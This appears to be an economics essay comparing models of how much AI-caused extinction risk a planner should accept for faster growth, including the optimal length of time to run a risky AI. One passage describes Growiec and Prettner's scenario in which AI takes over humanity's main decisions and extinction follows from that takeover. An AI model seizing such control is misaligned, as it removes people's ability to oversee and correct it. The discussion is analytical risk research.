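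A rising share would have been one possible sign of an approaching singularity. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in economic data in a 2021 article, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Growiec and Prettner place him among those who expect growth to continue much as it has. Such tests cannot establish what would happen if machines became able to do every task, because the data come from a period when machines could do only some.

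The models may also assume too much growth without AI. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during the past 150 years, yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent. Jones raises the possibility that these inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next to do so. If growth would fall to 1 percent without AI and stay at 2 percent with it, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent under logarithmic utility and 2.6 percent with γ = 2, even though growth never rose.

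### Growth through accumulating machines

The bottleneck disappears if machines can do every task. Growiec and Prettner build their growth scenario on this case. In their model, output requires hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes both human thinking and computer programs. As long as some thinking requires people, output depends on the number of people and their skills, which investment in machines cannot multiply. Once computers can do all the thinking, more computing capacity provides more of both inputs, and output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines.

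Growth then no longer depends on making workers more productive. The economy can invest part of its output in more computers and robots, which produce still more output. Growiec and Prettner expect output to grow about as fast as computing capacity, which they estimate grows 20 to 30 percent a year based on Moore's Law, the long-run trend in computer hardware. They assume that energy and other physical inputs do not limit this growth.

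In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Growiec and Prettner are more optimistic about research, citing earlier work by Growiec in which fully automating either production or research is enough.

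The next table shows how the cutoff rises with the growth rate. The middle columns use the baseline, and the last two show Growiec and Prettner's results for a 3 percent discount rate.

| Growth with AI | Baseline, γ = 1 | Baseline, γ = 2 | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 19.5% | 0.18% |
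| 20% | 56.3% | 5.9% | 34.9% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 6.3% | 45.4% | 0.28% |
| 40% | 73.1% | 6.5% | 52.9% | 0.30% |

The two calibrations give very different levels, but in both of them faster growth runs into a limit once utility is bounded. With γ = 1.5, extending Growiec and Prettner's calculation to an immediate singularity raises the cutoff only to about 0.36 percent. (The text of their paper gives the figure for 30 percent growth as 0.0028 percent, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.)

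These cutoffs also ignore the consumption that an economy gives up to grow through accumulation. In Growiec and Prettner's model, saving more makes the economy grow faster but leaves less to consume in the meantime. If reaching 30 percent growth meant halving consumption at the start, the baseline cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 6.3 to 5.5 percent. Under logarithmic utility, the cutoff would barely change, because most of the benefit comes later.

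Growiec and Prettner conclude that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions, because slow decisions by managers, politicians and generals would hold back an otherwise automated economy. In their model, this takeover is also how extinction comes about. They expect a smaller rise in growth if AI became capable of making these decisions but people stayed in charge. On this view, a society cannot have 30 percent growth and keep control over its most important decisions.

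### Automated research

Singularities come from a feedback loop in research, described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). As AI systems improve, they add to the research workforce, and this larger workforce produces still better AI systems.

Whether the process explodes depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find. In the model in Jones's slides, if machines do all research, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines, A is the stock of ideas, and φ measures how existing ideas affect research, with a positive φ meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier. If the stock of machines grows in proportion to the economy, and the economy in proportion to the stock of ideas, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^φ. Growth is steady if φ is zero, but if φ is positive, every increase in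 A raises the growth rate, and output becomes infinite after 1/(φg) years, where g is the initial growth rate.

With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 10 percent, the singularity arrives after 20 years. The planner with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of 5.5 percent for this path, compared with 3.3 percent if growth stays at 2 percent for the 20 years before the singularity. Most of the difference comes from higher consumption during those 20 years.

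In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to several sectors and find two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

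If consumption grew normally for six years and then became infinite, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 5.7 percent, less than one percentage point above the cutoff for 10 percent growth forever. Whether automated research leads to a singularity matters enormously to a planner with logarithmic utility but very little to one whose utility is bounded.

A larger research workforce also speeds up progress only to the extent that researchers can divide up the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* rejects this assumption and concludes that an explosion is still probable but could come later.

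### Does AI research already sustain its own acceleration?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this outcome is not inevitable. Feedback produces an explosion only if it is strong enough. Better computers have long helped engineers design better computers without causing one.

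Cunningham and eight other economists estimated the strength of this feedback loop in September 2026. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation follows one trip around the loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if an improvement in algorithms leads to a larger further improvement.

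Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and multiplying the efficiency of algorithms by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

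They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but engineers at Anthropic more recently reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the gain over the same period would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

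The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also expect that the gain per point is rising, so an average over the period may understate the current gain. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold rate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for the whole process of building a model, including one of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself if engineers' productivity had really quadrupled. If productivity had only doubled,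 the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be 4 percent per point and the loop would again fall short. The available data do not settle whether the loop sustains itself, but the calculation shows which measurements would.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose a system needs two algorithms, each using half of its computing power, and AI improves only one. Making that one infinitely efficient would only double the system's overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments and training, could also end an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also mention political resistance, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

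For the planner, the more important uncertainty is whether faster AI research would raise consumption. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mostly in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could then become much more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, while growth in most of the economy barely changed. In the model, this would raise δ without raising U_AI.

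### When the form of the benefit is uncertain

A planner who does not know which form the benefit will take should average the welfare each would bring. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI raises consumption by 1 percent once and a 10 percent chance that it brings 10 percent growth forever. If the extinction risk is the same in both cases, the cutoff is 5.5 percent under logarithmic utility and 0.58 percent with γ = 2. The growth case provides 98 percent of the expected gain under logarithmic utility and 88 percent with γ = 2. Under logarithmic utility, any chance of a singularity makes average welfare infinite and the cutoff 100 percent.

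But the risk is probably higher in the transformative case, as Jones conjectures. If only transformative AI is dangerous, the planner with γ = 2 adopts as long as its extinction risk is below 5.5 percent, slightly more than the 4.9 percent that applies when fast growth is certain. At that threshold, the overall chance of extinction is 0.55 percent, because AI has only a one in ten chance of being transformative. Doubts about whether AI will transform the economy lower both the expected benefit and the expected danger, so they provide little reason to change how much risk to accept from an AI that does.

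## How the acceptable risk changes with the parameters

The baseline cutoffs of 36 percent (logarithmic utility) and 4.9 percent (γ = 2) both assume that a year of life is worth six years' consumption and that the planner discounts at 2 percent. Economists disagree about those two numbers as well as about γ. When AI leaves death rates unchanged, Jones's formula for the cutoff rearranges to

δ* = [(g_AI − g0) / (v r + (1 + (γ − 1)v) g_AI)] × [r / (r + (γ − 1) g0)],

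with all rates written as decimals. The right-hand fraction, which also appears in the formula for an immediate singularity, allows for ordinary growth catching up with AI. Call it the catch-up fraction. It equals 1 under logarithmic utility and is smaller when γ is above 1. In the baseline with γ = 2, the left-hand fraction is 9.8 percent and the catch-up fraction is one-half, which gives 4.9 percent.

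### Risk aversion

A higher γ reduces how much AI can add to utility. At today's consumption, the gap between the utility of a year of life and its ceiling is 1/(γ − 1), which is 2 units at γ = 1.5, 1 unit at γ = 2 and half a unit at γ = 3. Ordinary growth also narrows the gap faster when γ is higher. At 2 percent growth, the gap halves in about 69 years at γ = 1.5, 35 years at γ = 2 and 17 years at γ = 3. The planner is therefore risking extinction for a smaller improvement that lasts for less time.

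| Risk aversion (γ) | 0.8 or less | 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in the baseline | 100% | 56% | 36% | 17% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Raising γ from 1, the logarithmic case, to 1.5 lowers the cutoff by nearly three-quarters. Growiec and Prettner use a range of 0.7 to 2, which they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. Across that range the baseline cutoff falls from 100 percent to 4.9 percent, so the evidence on γ leaves the planner's decision open for almost any risk that experts have suggested.

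The acceptable risk reaches 100 percent at low γ because total welfare becomes infinite. When γ is below 1, utility rises as a power of consumption. If growth is fast enough, utility rises faster than discounting shrinks it, and total welfare is infinite even though consumption is finite in every year. In the baseline, this happens at γ = 0.8. Growiec and Prettner have the same problem with γ = 0.7. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, even their ordinary growth of 1.75 percent makes welfare infinite, so the planner cannot compare the two futures.

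A planner who is unsure about γ should average welfare across the possible utility functions, not average the cutoffs. Suppose the planner thinks γ = 2 is 90 percent likely and logarithmic utility 10 percent likely. Expected welfare is then 327.5 without AI and 362.5 with it, and the cutoff is 9.7 percent, twice the cutoff for γ = 2 alone. Although logarithmic utility is unlikely, it accounts for more than half of the expected gain because the gain is so much larger under it. This calculation assumes that an extra dollar today is equally valuable under both functions. That is a natural convention, but no observation requires it, and scaling the functions differently would change the result.

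Despite its name, γ does not capture a dislike of gambling with whole futures, because the planner simply maximizes expected welfare. Growiec and Prettner suggest that later work use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which have separate parameters for attitudes to risk and for the willingness to shift consumption between years. A simple example indicates the likely effect. If the planner maximizes the expected square root of total welfare, the cutoff becomes

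δ* = 1 − √(U_0/U_AI),

which is 20 percent under logarithmic utility and 2.5 percent with γ = 2. This amount of extra caution roughly halves the cutoffs, a much smaller change than the one from γ = 1 to γ = 2.

### The value of a year of life

Raising the value of a year of life, v, increases what the planner would lose to extinction but not the gain from AI, because it adds the same constant to every year of life with or without AI. With γ = 2, the gain is 16.7 units of welfare, and welfare without AI is 50v + 25. The acceptable odds of extinction are the gain divided by welfare without AI, so they are almost inversely proportional to v.

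| Value of a year of life (v) | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 24% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

By Jones's method, v = 3 corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $5 million and v = 12 to about $19 million, compared with the $10 million he starts from. The first row is an extreme case. Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v may not be able to fall below 1, since a year of life should be worth at least the consumption it makes possible. Even at v = 1, the cutoff for γ = 2 is half the logarithmic cutoff at v = 6. The logarithmic cutoff would fall to 4.9 percent only if v rose to 77, which corresponds to a value of a statistical life of more than $120 million. Plausible errors in v therefore change the cutoff by a factor of about two and cannot offset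 a wrong γ.

Since v rises with income, the same AI becomes less acceptable as a society gets richer. With γ = 2, a society with half of American consumption has a v of 2.5 and accepts a risk of up to 10 percent. After 35 years of ordinary growth, American consumption doubles from today's level, v rises to 13, and the cutoff falls to 2.4 percent. Under logarithmic utility, the cutoff falls only from 36 to 34 percent over the same period. A country that turns down a 5 percent risk today would have even more reason to turn it down a generation later, unless the technology had become safer.

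### Patience

A more patient planner accepts less extinction risk when γ = 2, but more under logarithmic utility.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 1.5 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 36% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 29% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
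| 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

A lower discount rate gives the distant future more weight, which increases both the expected loss from extinction and the expected gain from AI-driven growth. Which increases faster depends on whether AI still makes a difference to people in the distant future.

Under logarithmic utility, the advantage of 10 percent growth over 2 percent growth increases by 0.08 units of utility every year without end. As the discount rate r approaches zero, the late years dominate the total, and welfare becomes proportional to the growth rate. Growth of 10 percent then makes the future five times as good as growth of 2 percent, and the planner would accept an 80 percent chance of extinction to get it. Growiec and Prettner's results for logarithmic utility follow the same pattern. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, their cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises from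 13 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 68 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent.

With γ = 2, the advantage of AI fades as people in the slower-growing society also approach the ceiling. Even with no discounting, the total gain from AI over all future years is only 40 units per person, or about $1.6 million at today's consumption of $40,000. But the welfare that extinction would destroy grows without limit as the discount rate falls to zero, so the acceptable risk falls toward zero too. Without AI, that welfare is 325 units at a discount rate of 2 percent and 1,360 at 0.5 percent. Jones makes the same point about an immediate singularity. If γ is above 1 and the future is effectively undiscounted, no extinction risk is worth taking, even for infinite consumption. He compares this to the philosopher William MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future*.

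Very impatient planners are slightly more cautious again, because the benefits of faster growth take time to build up. With γ = 2, the cutoff peaks at 5.7 percent when r is a little below 5 percent and declines slowly as r rises further.

Low values of r are plausible. In Jones's formula, r is zero if the population is constant, so that births and deaths cancel out, and the planner does not discount utility just because it comes later. The only remaining reason to discount is the chance that something other than AI ends humanity first. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's view that natural threats alone would leave humanity an expected few hundred thousand years or more. They think nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. An expected 10,000 years would mean a discount rate of 0.01 percent. At that rate the cutoff is 0.06 percent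 with γ = 2 and almost 80 percent under logarithmic utility, so two planners who agree about the value of future people could have cutoffs that differ by a factor of 1,400.

The 80 percent figure is very sensitive to γ, though. For any γ above 1, the catch-up fraction goes to zero as the discount rate r does. With γ = 1.01, the cutoff is 25 percent at a discount rate of 0.01 percent, and it keeps falling as the rate falls. No estimate of risk aversion is precise enough to distinguish 1 from 1.01, so this part of the model can give a very patient planner almost any answer.

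### Longer lives

When utility is bounded, a fall in death rates raises the acceptable risk far more than any plausible gain in consumption does. Jones supposes that the AI also cures diseases and halves the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With growth at 10 percent, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2 and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3. The bound on utility does not limit the value of extra years of life, and extinction takes away years of life too, so Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units". Halving the death rate lowers r from 2 to 1.5 percent in the future with AI, which makes an endless future at constant utility worth 67 present years instead of 50. With γ = 2, this alone would justify a risk of 26 percent even if AI added nothing to growth. The effect is stronger when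 people are more patient. Lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the cutoff for an immediate singularity with γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them.

How far this result applies depends on whose lives count. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. If births fell by as much as deaths, r would stay at 2 percent and the cutoff for γ = 2 would return to 4.9 percent. In Jones's second example, the number of births each year is constant and doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, but the population also doubles. A planner who sees descendants as full replacements for the dead, like the family in Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom*, would not treat the two risks as interchangeable. People who care only about their own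 survival would, and the 29 percent cutoff still applies to someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year, not counting the risk of dying.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are so much lower

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about a risk of immediate extinction and get far lower answers once γ is above 1. With a discount rate of 3 percent and an AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent, their planner accepts a risk of 45 percent under logarithmic utility, 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. An earlier version of their paper treated γ = 2 as the realistic case and gave 0.001 percent as its main result. The revised version treats γ = 1.5 as realistic, which raises the main result more than two hundredfold, to 0.28 percent.

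Their growth and discount rates do not explain the gap with Jones. With v = 6 and γ = 2, moving from the baseline to their rates raises the cutoff, from 4.9 to about 8 percent. The difference comes from v, which Growiec and Prettner do not set directly. In their utility function it follows from γ and from c_0, today's consumption in multiples of the subsistence minimum:

v = (c_0^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log c_0 when γ = 1.

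Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs for logarithmic utility imply a c_0 of about 47,000, and the same number reproduces their results for the other values of γ. Anyone can check this with the replication files they released in May 2026. The number is close to American consumption per person in dollars, which suggests that the unit of consumption is one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption under logarithmic utility, 430 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2.

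| Risk aversion (γ) | Implied v | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Same model, subsistence at $1,000 a year | Same model, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 9.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 8% |

The last two columns keep the same growth and discount rates and change only the level of annual consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Raising that level from $1 to $1,000 makes the cutoff for γ = 2 a thousand times as high. If consumption today is $40,000, matching v = 6 would require a level of about $2,500 with γ = 1.5 and $5,700 with γ = 2.

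This is because people in Growiec and Prettner's calibration can gain almost no utility from more consumption. With γ = 2, someone who lives on $10 a year already has 90 percent of the highest possible utility, and someone with today's consumption has 99.998 percent. Thirty percent growth can add only the remaining 0.002 percent. In Jones's calibration, someone with today's consumption has 86 percent of the maximum, so growth from AI can add up to 14 percent.

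Raising γ in their model therefore lowers the cutoff both directly and by increasing v. If v stayed at 11, raising γ from 1 to 2 would lower the cutoff from 45 to 4.6 percent. The rise in v from 11 to 47,000 lowers it by a further factor of about 4,000. Jones instead chooses a new constant ū for each γ, so that v is always 6 at today's consumption.

Growiec and Prettner give two reasons for their normalization. First, death has a utility of zero in their model, so utility must be positive for anyone who is alive, and a person whose consumption falls below the minimum dies. Second, dividing by the minimum makes utility independent of the currency used to measure consumption. Both are good reasons to include a subsistence minimum in the formula, but neither supports setting it at one dollar a year. The results are independent of the unit only if the minimum is a real quantity that someone has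 estimated. If it is simply one unit of whatever currency the data come in, measuring consumption in cents would lower the cutoff for γ = 2 by another factor of 100.

The implied values of life are also far higher than people's behaviour suggests. At consumption of $40,000, a v of 430 makes a year of life worth about $17 million, and a v of 47,000 makes it worth $1.9 billion. American policymakers would spend about $10 to spare one person a one-in-a-million risk of death, whereas a v of 47,000 values the same reduction at about $75,000 for someone with 40 years left to live. Under logarithmic utility, the implied value of a statistical life is about $17 million, which is within the range that economists might debate. Growiec and Prettner's 45 percent is therefore comparable with Jones's figures, but their 0.28 and 0.001 percent are not.

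Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion is that, with a realistic γ, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. For immediate extinction, that conclusion depends on the implied v. With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, the same planner would accept a risk of up to 16 percent in return for 30 percent growth. Growiec and Prettner ask readers to treat their results with caution.

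A planner might still think that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive and the loss of the generations that would have followed. A very high v could express that, but it would make the badness of extinction depend on γ and a currency unit, which there is no reason to do. It would be clearer to keep v = 6 and add a separate loss for extinction. To get an acceptable risk of 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5, the planner would have to count extinction as more than 50 times as bad as losing all the welfare people would have enjoyed with AI. To get 0.001 percent with γ = 2, the planner would have to count it as about 6,800 times as bad.

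## Choosing how long to run a risky AI

In the first model of his 2023 paper, Jones lets the planner run the AI for T years and then switch it off. The planner can therefore accept part of the AI's danger, whereas a yes-or-no choice would mean accepting all of it or none.

While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate g and humanity faces an annual extinction hazard h. After T years, consumption per person is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, ten years of use multiply consumption by 2.7 and carry a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survives until the AI is turned off, it faces no further risk, and consumption stays at its new level forever because Jones leaves growth without AI out of this model.

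He simplifies further by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at the moment of choice, which makes the model "essentially static". The Markus' Academy lecture summary therefore describes T as how intensively society uses the AI, which can be thought of as years of use.

### The stopping rule

With starting consumption set to 1, expected welfare per person is

e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT)) / r.

Consider one more year of use when consumption has reached c. It puts a share h of everyone's future at stake, which costs h × u(c) for each year of that future. It also raises consumption by a share g, which is worth g × u′(c)c a year. The planner continues as long as the gain is larger. Dividing both sides by u′(c)c turns the left side into the value of a year of life, so the best stopping point satisfies

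v(c*) = g/h.

The planner should stop the AI when a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and h is the extinction hazard. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, so the planner starts the AI and runs it until growth has raised that value to 10. Population and the discount rate scale the gain and the loss equally, so a planner who cares a great deal about future generations stops at the same point as one who hardly cares about them.

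Equivalently, the planner stops when utility's percentage growth rate is no higher than h. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 10 percent consumption growth adds 0.1 units of utility every year, which is 1.7 percent of today's 6 units but only 1 percent of the 10 units that people enjoy after 40 years.

Substituting the utility functions gives c* and the length of the run, T*. Writing v for today's value of a year of life,

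c* = e^(g/h − v) and T* = 1/h − v/g when γ = 1,

c* = [(g/h + 1/(γ−1)) / (v + 1/(γ−1))]^(1/(γ−1)) and T* = (log c*)/g when γ is above 1.

If c* comes out below 1, the planner never starts. Jones's results for 10 percent growth are as follows.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use, h = 1% | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Years of use, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
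| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Jones chose 10 percent growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. He estimates that, in a standard model of research-driven growth, a 10 percent rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

The rows differ so much because v rises faster with consumption when γ is higher. Raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but only a 57 percent increase when γ = 2.

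The 33 percent in the first row is the risk the planner chooses when it can always get more growth by taking more risk. It is not the maximum risk the planner would accept, although it happens to match the logarithmic cutoff in Jones's slides. The same planner would accept a risk of up to 40 percent for a 55-fold gain if the only alternative were no growth.

The choice of 40 years is also sensitive to how cautious the planner is, because the last years of the run add little expected welfare. Stopping after 20 years would keep 78 percent of the gain in expected welfare and cut the total extinction risk from 33 percent to 18 percent. A planner only slightly more cautious than Jones's might stop decades earlier.

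Running the AI too long is a worse mistake when utility is bounded. With γ = 2, running it for more than about 10 years leaves expected welfare lower than never using it, and running it for 40 years lowers expected welfare by 22 percent. A planner who thinks γ = 1 and γ = 2 are equally likely, and who values an extra dollar today equally under both, should stop after about 10 years.

### When the AI is not worth starting

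At today's consumption, v is 6, so the planner uses the AI only if the growth rate g is more than 6 times the hazard h. With 10 percent growth, the hazard must be below about 1.7 percent a year. This threshold is the same for every γ because v starts at 6 in every case. The value of γ affects only how long the planner runs an AI whose hazard is below the threshold.

Under logarithmic utility, small differences in the hazard near the threshold greatly change the best length of run. It is 40 years at a hazard of 1 percent, 6.7 years at 1.5 percent and zero at 1.7 percent. Jones notes that the uncertainty about the danger surely spans both 1 and 2 percent. The value of a year of life, v, matters about as much, since each extra unit shortens the best run by ten years. If v were 9, roughly what Jones's calibration gives when later years of life are discounted, the best run at a 1 percent hazard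 would fall from 40 years to 10, and the threshold would fall to 1.1 percent.

Only the ratio of growth to hazard affects c* and the total risk. An AI that brings twice the growth at twice the annual hazard should run for half as long, and it would leave people equally rich at the same total risk. More growth at the same hazard makes the AI more worth running, but with bounded utility the planner runs it only slightly longer. If growth is 30 percent and the hazard 1 percent, the best run is 80 years under logarithmic utility, twice as long as before. With γ = 2, it is 5 years instead of 4.5.

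The planner decides based on average consumption, but people above and below the average would want to stop at different times. If they share the same γ, each wants to stop when their own consumption reaches c*. Someone who starts with half the average consumption needs seven more years of 10 percent growth to reach c* than the average person does. At a hazard of 2 percent, the average American never wants to use the AI, but with γ = 2 anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year does. Under logarithmic utility, the threshold is about $15,000. Most of the world's people might therefore disagree with a planner who used American averages, though the utility function is less reliable at low incomes.

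### Why a safer AI can mean more total risk

A lower annual hazard makes each year of use safer, but it also makes a longer run worthwhile. Under logarithmic utility, the total risk over the whole run is

1 − exp(−(1 − vh/g)),

which rises as the hazard falls. With γ = 2, the total risk rises at first and then falls.

| Annual hazard (h) | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
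|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 9,940 | 63% | 50 | 0.5% |

Under logarithmic utility, making the AI ten times safer than in Jones's first example nearly doubles the chance of extinction, because the planner runs it for much longer. At a constant hazard h, people would survive for an average of 1/h years if the AI ran forever. The optimal run is 60 years shorter than this average, so when the hazard is very low, the planner runs the AI for almost 1/h years. The chance of surviving 1/h years is 1/e, or 37 percent, so the total risk has a limit of 63 percent. The planner still prefers the safer AI because it makes the survivors far richer.

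With γ = 2, the total risk peaks at 5.4 percent, at a hazard of about 0.6 percent a year, when the planner runs the AI for a little over nine years. At lower hazards, each halving of the hazard adds at most seven or eight years to the run, which is too little to offset the lower annual risk. With γ = 3, the total risk peaks at 2.9 percent.

The 63 percent limit depends on growth never ending. Running the AI for 940 years at 10 percent growth would multiply consumption by more than 10^40. If consumption could not exceed a thousand times today's level, there would be no reason to run the AI for more than 69 years. Under logarithmic utility, the total risk would then be 29 percent at a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and 7 percent at 0.1 percent a year. With any such ceiling, making the AI safe enough would reduce the total risk to humanity.

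All these limits apply to an AI that raises only consumption. Houlden adds population growth at rate n while the AI runs, which might come from better medicine, the settlement of other planets or digital minds. The stopping rule becomes v(c*) = g/(h − n), because the added people offset the expected loss of people. If n is 0.5 percent and h is 1 percent, the planner runs the AI as long as it would at a hazard of 0.5 percent without population growth, but still faces a 1 percent hazard each year. Total risk is then 75 percent under logarithmic utility and 10 percent with γ = 2. If n is at least h, the planner never has a reason to stop.

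### Growth and danger that arrive over time

Treating everything as immediate does not by itself change the stopping date. Suppose consumption grows by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, with a 1 percent extinction hazard each year. One more year of use still carries a 1 percent risk of losing the future and still raises consumption in every later year by 10 percent, so the rule is again v(c*) = g/h. Timing affects only how much the run is worth. Under logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2 percent, the 40-year run raises expected welfare by 9 percent, compared with 12 percent in Jones's static version.

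Growth without AI makes much more difference. If consumption would grow at rate g0 anyway, both before and after a shutdown, the AI adds only g − g0 a year. Extinction also destroys a richer future. The planner should then stop when the average value of a year of life, taken over the whole discounted future, reaches (g − g0)/h. For logarithmic utility this condition is

v(c*) + g0/r = (g − g0)/h.

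With 2 percent growth without the AI, the ratio on the right falls from 10 to 8. Under logarithmic utility, the average on the left starts at 7, so the planner runs the AI for only 10 years instead of 40, at a total risk of 9.5 percent. With γ = 2, the average starts at 13, which exceeds 8, so the planner never uses the AI. The hazard would have to be below about 0.6 percent a year for this planner to use it.

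Houlden made the same change and found that the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 under near-logarithmic utility. He judged the effect modest overall, because it shrinks when AI brings 30 percent growth. But at 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent, the change overturns Jones's answer for γ = 2 and γ = 3.

The discount rate also matters again, because the planner now compares AI with a future that improves even without it. Under logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI is 16 years at a discount rate of 5 percent, 10 years at 2 percent and zero at 1 percent. More patient planners stop sooner because they give more weight to the richer future that extinction would prevent.

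Jones also assumes that fast growth begins as soon as the AI is turned on. In his October 2025 slides, he notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. If an AI is dangerous from the first day but raises growth only later, people bear the risk in the early years without the faster growth. In the static model with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner would accept an additional one-off risk of at most 10.5 percent for the whole run under logarithmic utility, 1.4 percent with γ = 2 and 0.7 percent with γ = 3. The planner would therefore tolerate about 11 years, 16 months and 9 months of danger without faster growth, respectively.

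### What survives the shutdown

Jones assumes that people keep everything they gained from the AI after switching it off. This is most plausible if the gains are ideas. His slides distinguish an AI that helps make goods from one that helps make ideas, such as better chips, robots and medical technologies. A new drug still works after the AI that discovered it is switched off. But if an AI runs the factories, people lose its output when they switch it off.

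Suppose that consumption grows by 10 percent a year while the AI is on, but each year of use adds only 8 percent to the consumption people can keep. The static model counts only what people keep, so at a hazard of 1 percent the optimal running time falls from 40 years to 25 under logarithmic utility and from 4.5 years to 3.1 with γ = 2. If each year adds less than 6 percent to what people can keep, the planner never turns the AI on.

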